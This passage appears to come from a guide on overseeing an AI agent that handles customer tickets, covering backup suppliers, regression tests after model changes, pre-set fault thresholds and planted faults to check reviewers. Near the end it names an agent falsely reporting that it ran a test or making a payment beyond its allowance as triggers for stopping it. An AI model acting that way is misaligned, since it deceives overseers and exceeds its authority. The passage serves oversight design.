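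A second supplier is useful only if the firm has tried it on real work. The firm could send it 50 randomly chosen tickets every few months and include the results in its blind reviews. If the second supplier is also an AI agent that charges $5 a ticket, and its work is no worse, the trial adds little to the firm's costs. The firm should check that the two suppliers don't use the same model, because agents built on the same model would share many faults and might become unavailable on the same day.

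The firm should also run a fixed set of test tickets after every change of model and compare the results ticket by ticket. Suppose the old version solved 160 of 200 and the new one solves 150. If 20 tickets that used to pass now fail and 10 that used to fail now pass, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. That is a good reason to read the 20 new failures, though not enough to reject the new version. If most of them involve refunds, the firm can keep refunds away from the agent while it investigates. Results also vary between runs of the same model, so the firm should first run the old version twice to see how many tickets get a different result without a change of model.

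Finally, the firm should decide in advance how many faults would make it withdraw the work. In the earlier cost example, reviewers catch four-fifths of faulty tickets, so the true rate is a quarter higher than the one they report. The firm could set these limits:

| Share of tickets that reviewers find faulty | Estimated true share | Full cost per ticket | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | $225 | Continues as normal |
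| 20% | 25% | $315 | Gives the agent no new kinds of ticket and moves some work to the second supplier |
| 30% | 37.5% | $405 | Withdraws all the tickets, because doing them in-house costs $400 |

The limits work only while reviewers keep catching four-fifths of the faults. If they grow tired and catch only half, a true fault rate of 37.5% will appear as 19%, and the firm will keep losing money. Planting known faults every month would reveal the drop in the share caught. The firm should also set separate limits for tickets where a fault could do more damage, and stop the agent at once after certain events, such as a false report that it ran a test or a payment larger than it is allowed to make.

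Writing down a limit before the work starts makes it harder for a manager to explain away bad results later. The firm still has to be able to act on that limit, so it could practise by having employees handle one kind of ticket instead of the agent for a week. If they can't find the instructions or no longer understand the code, the firm will learn this while the agent is still available.
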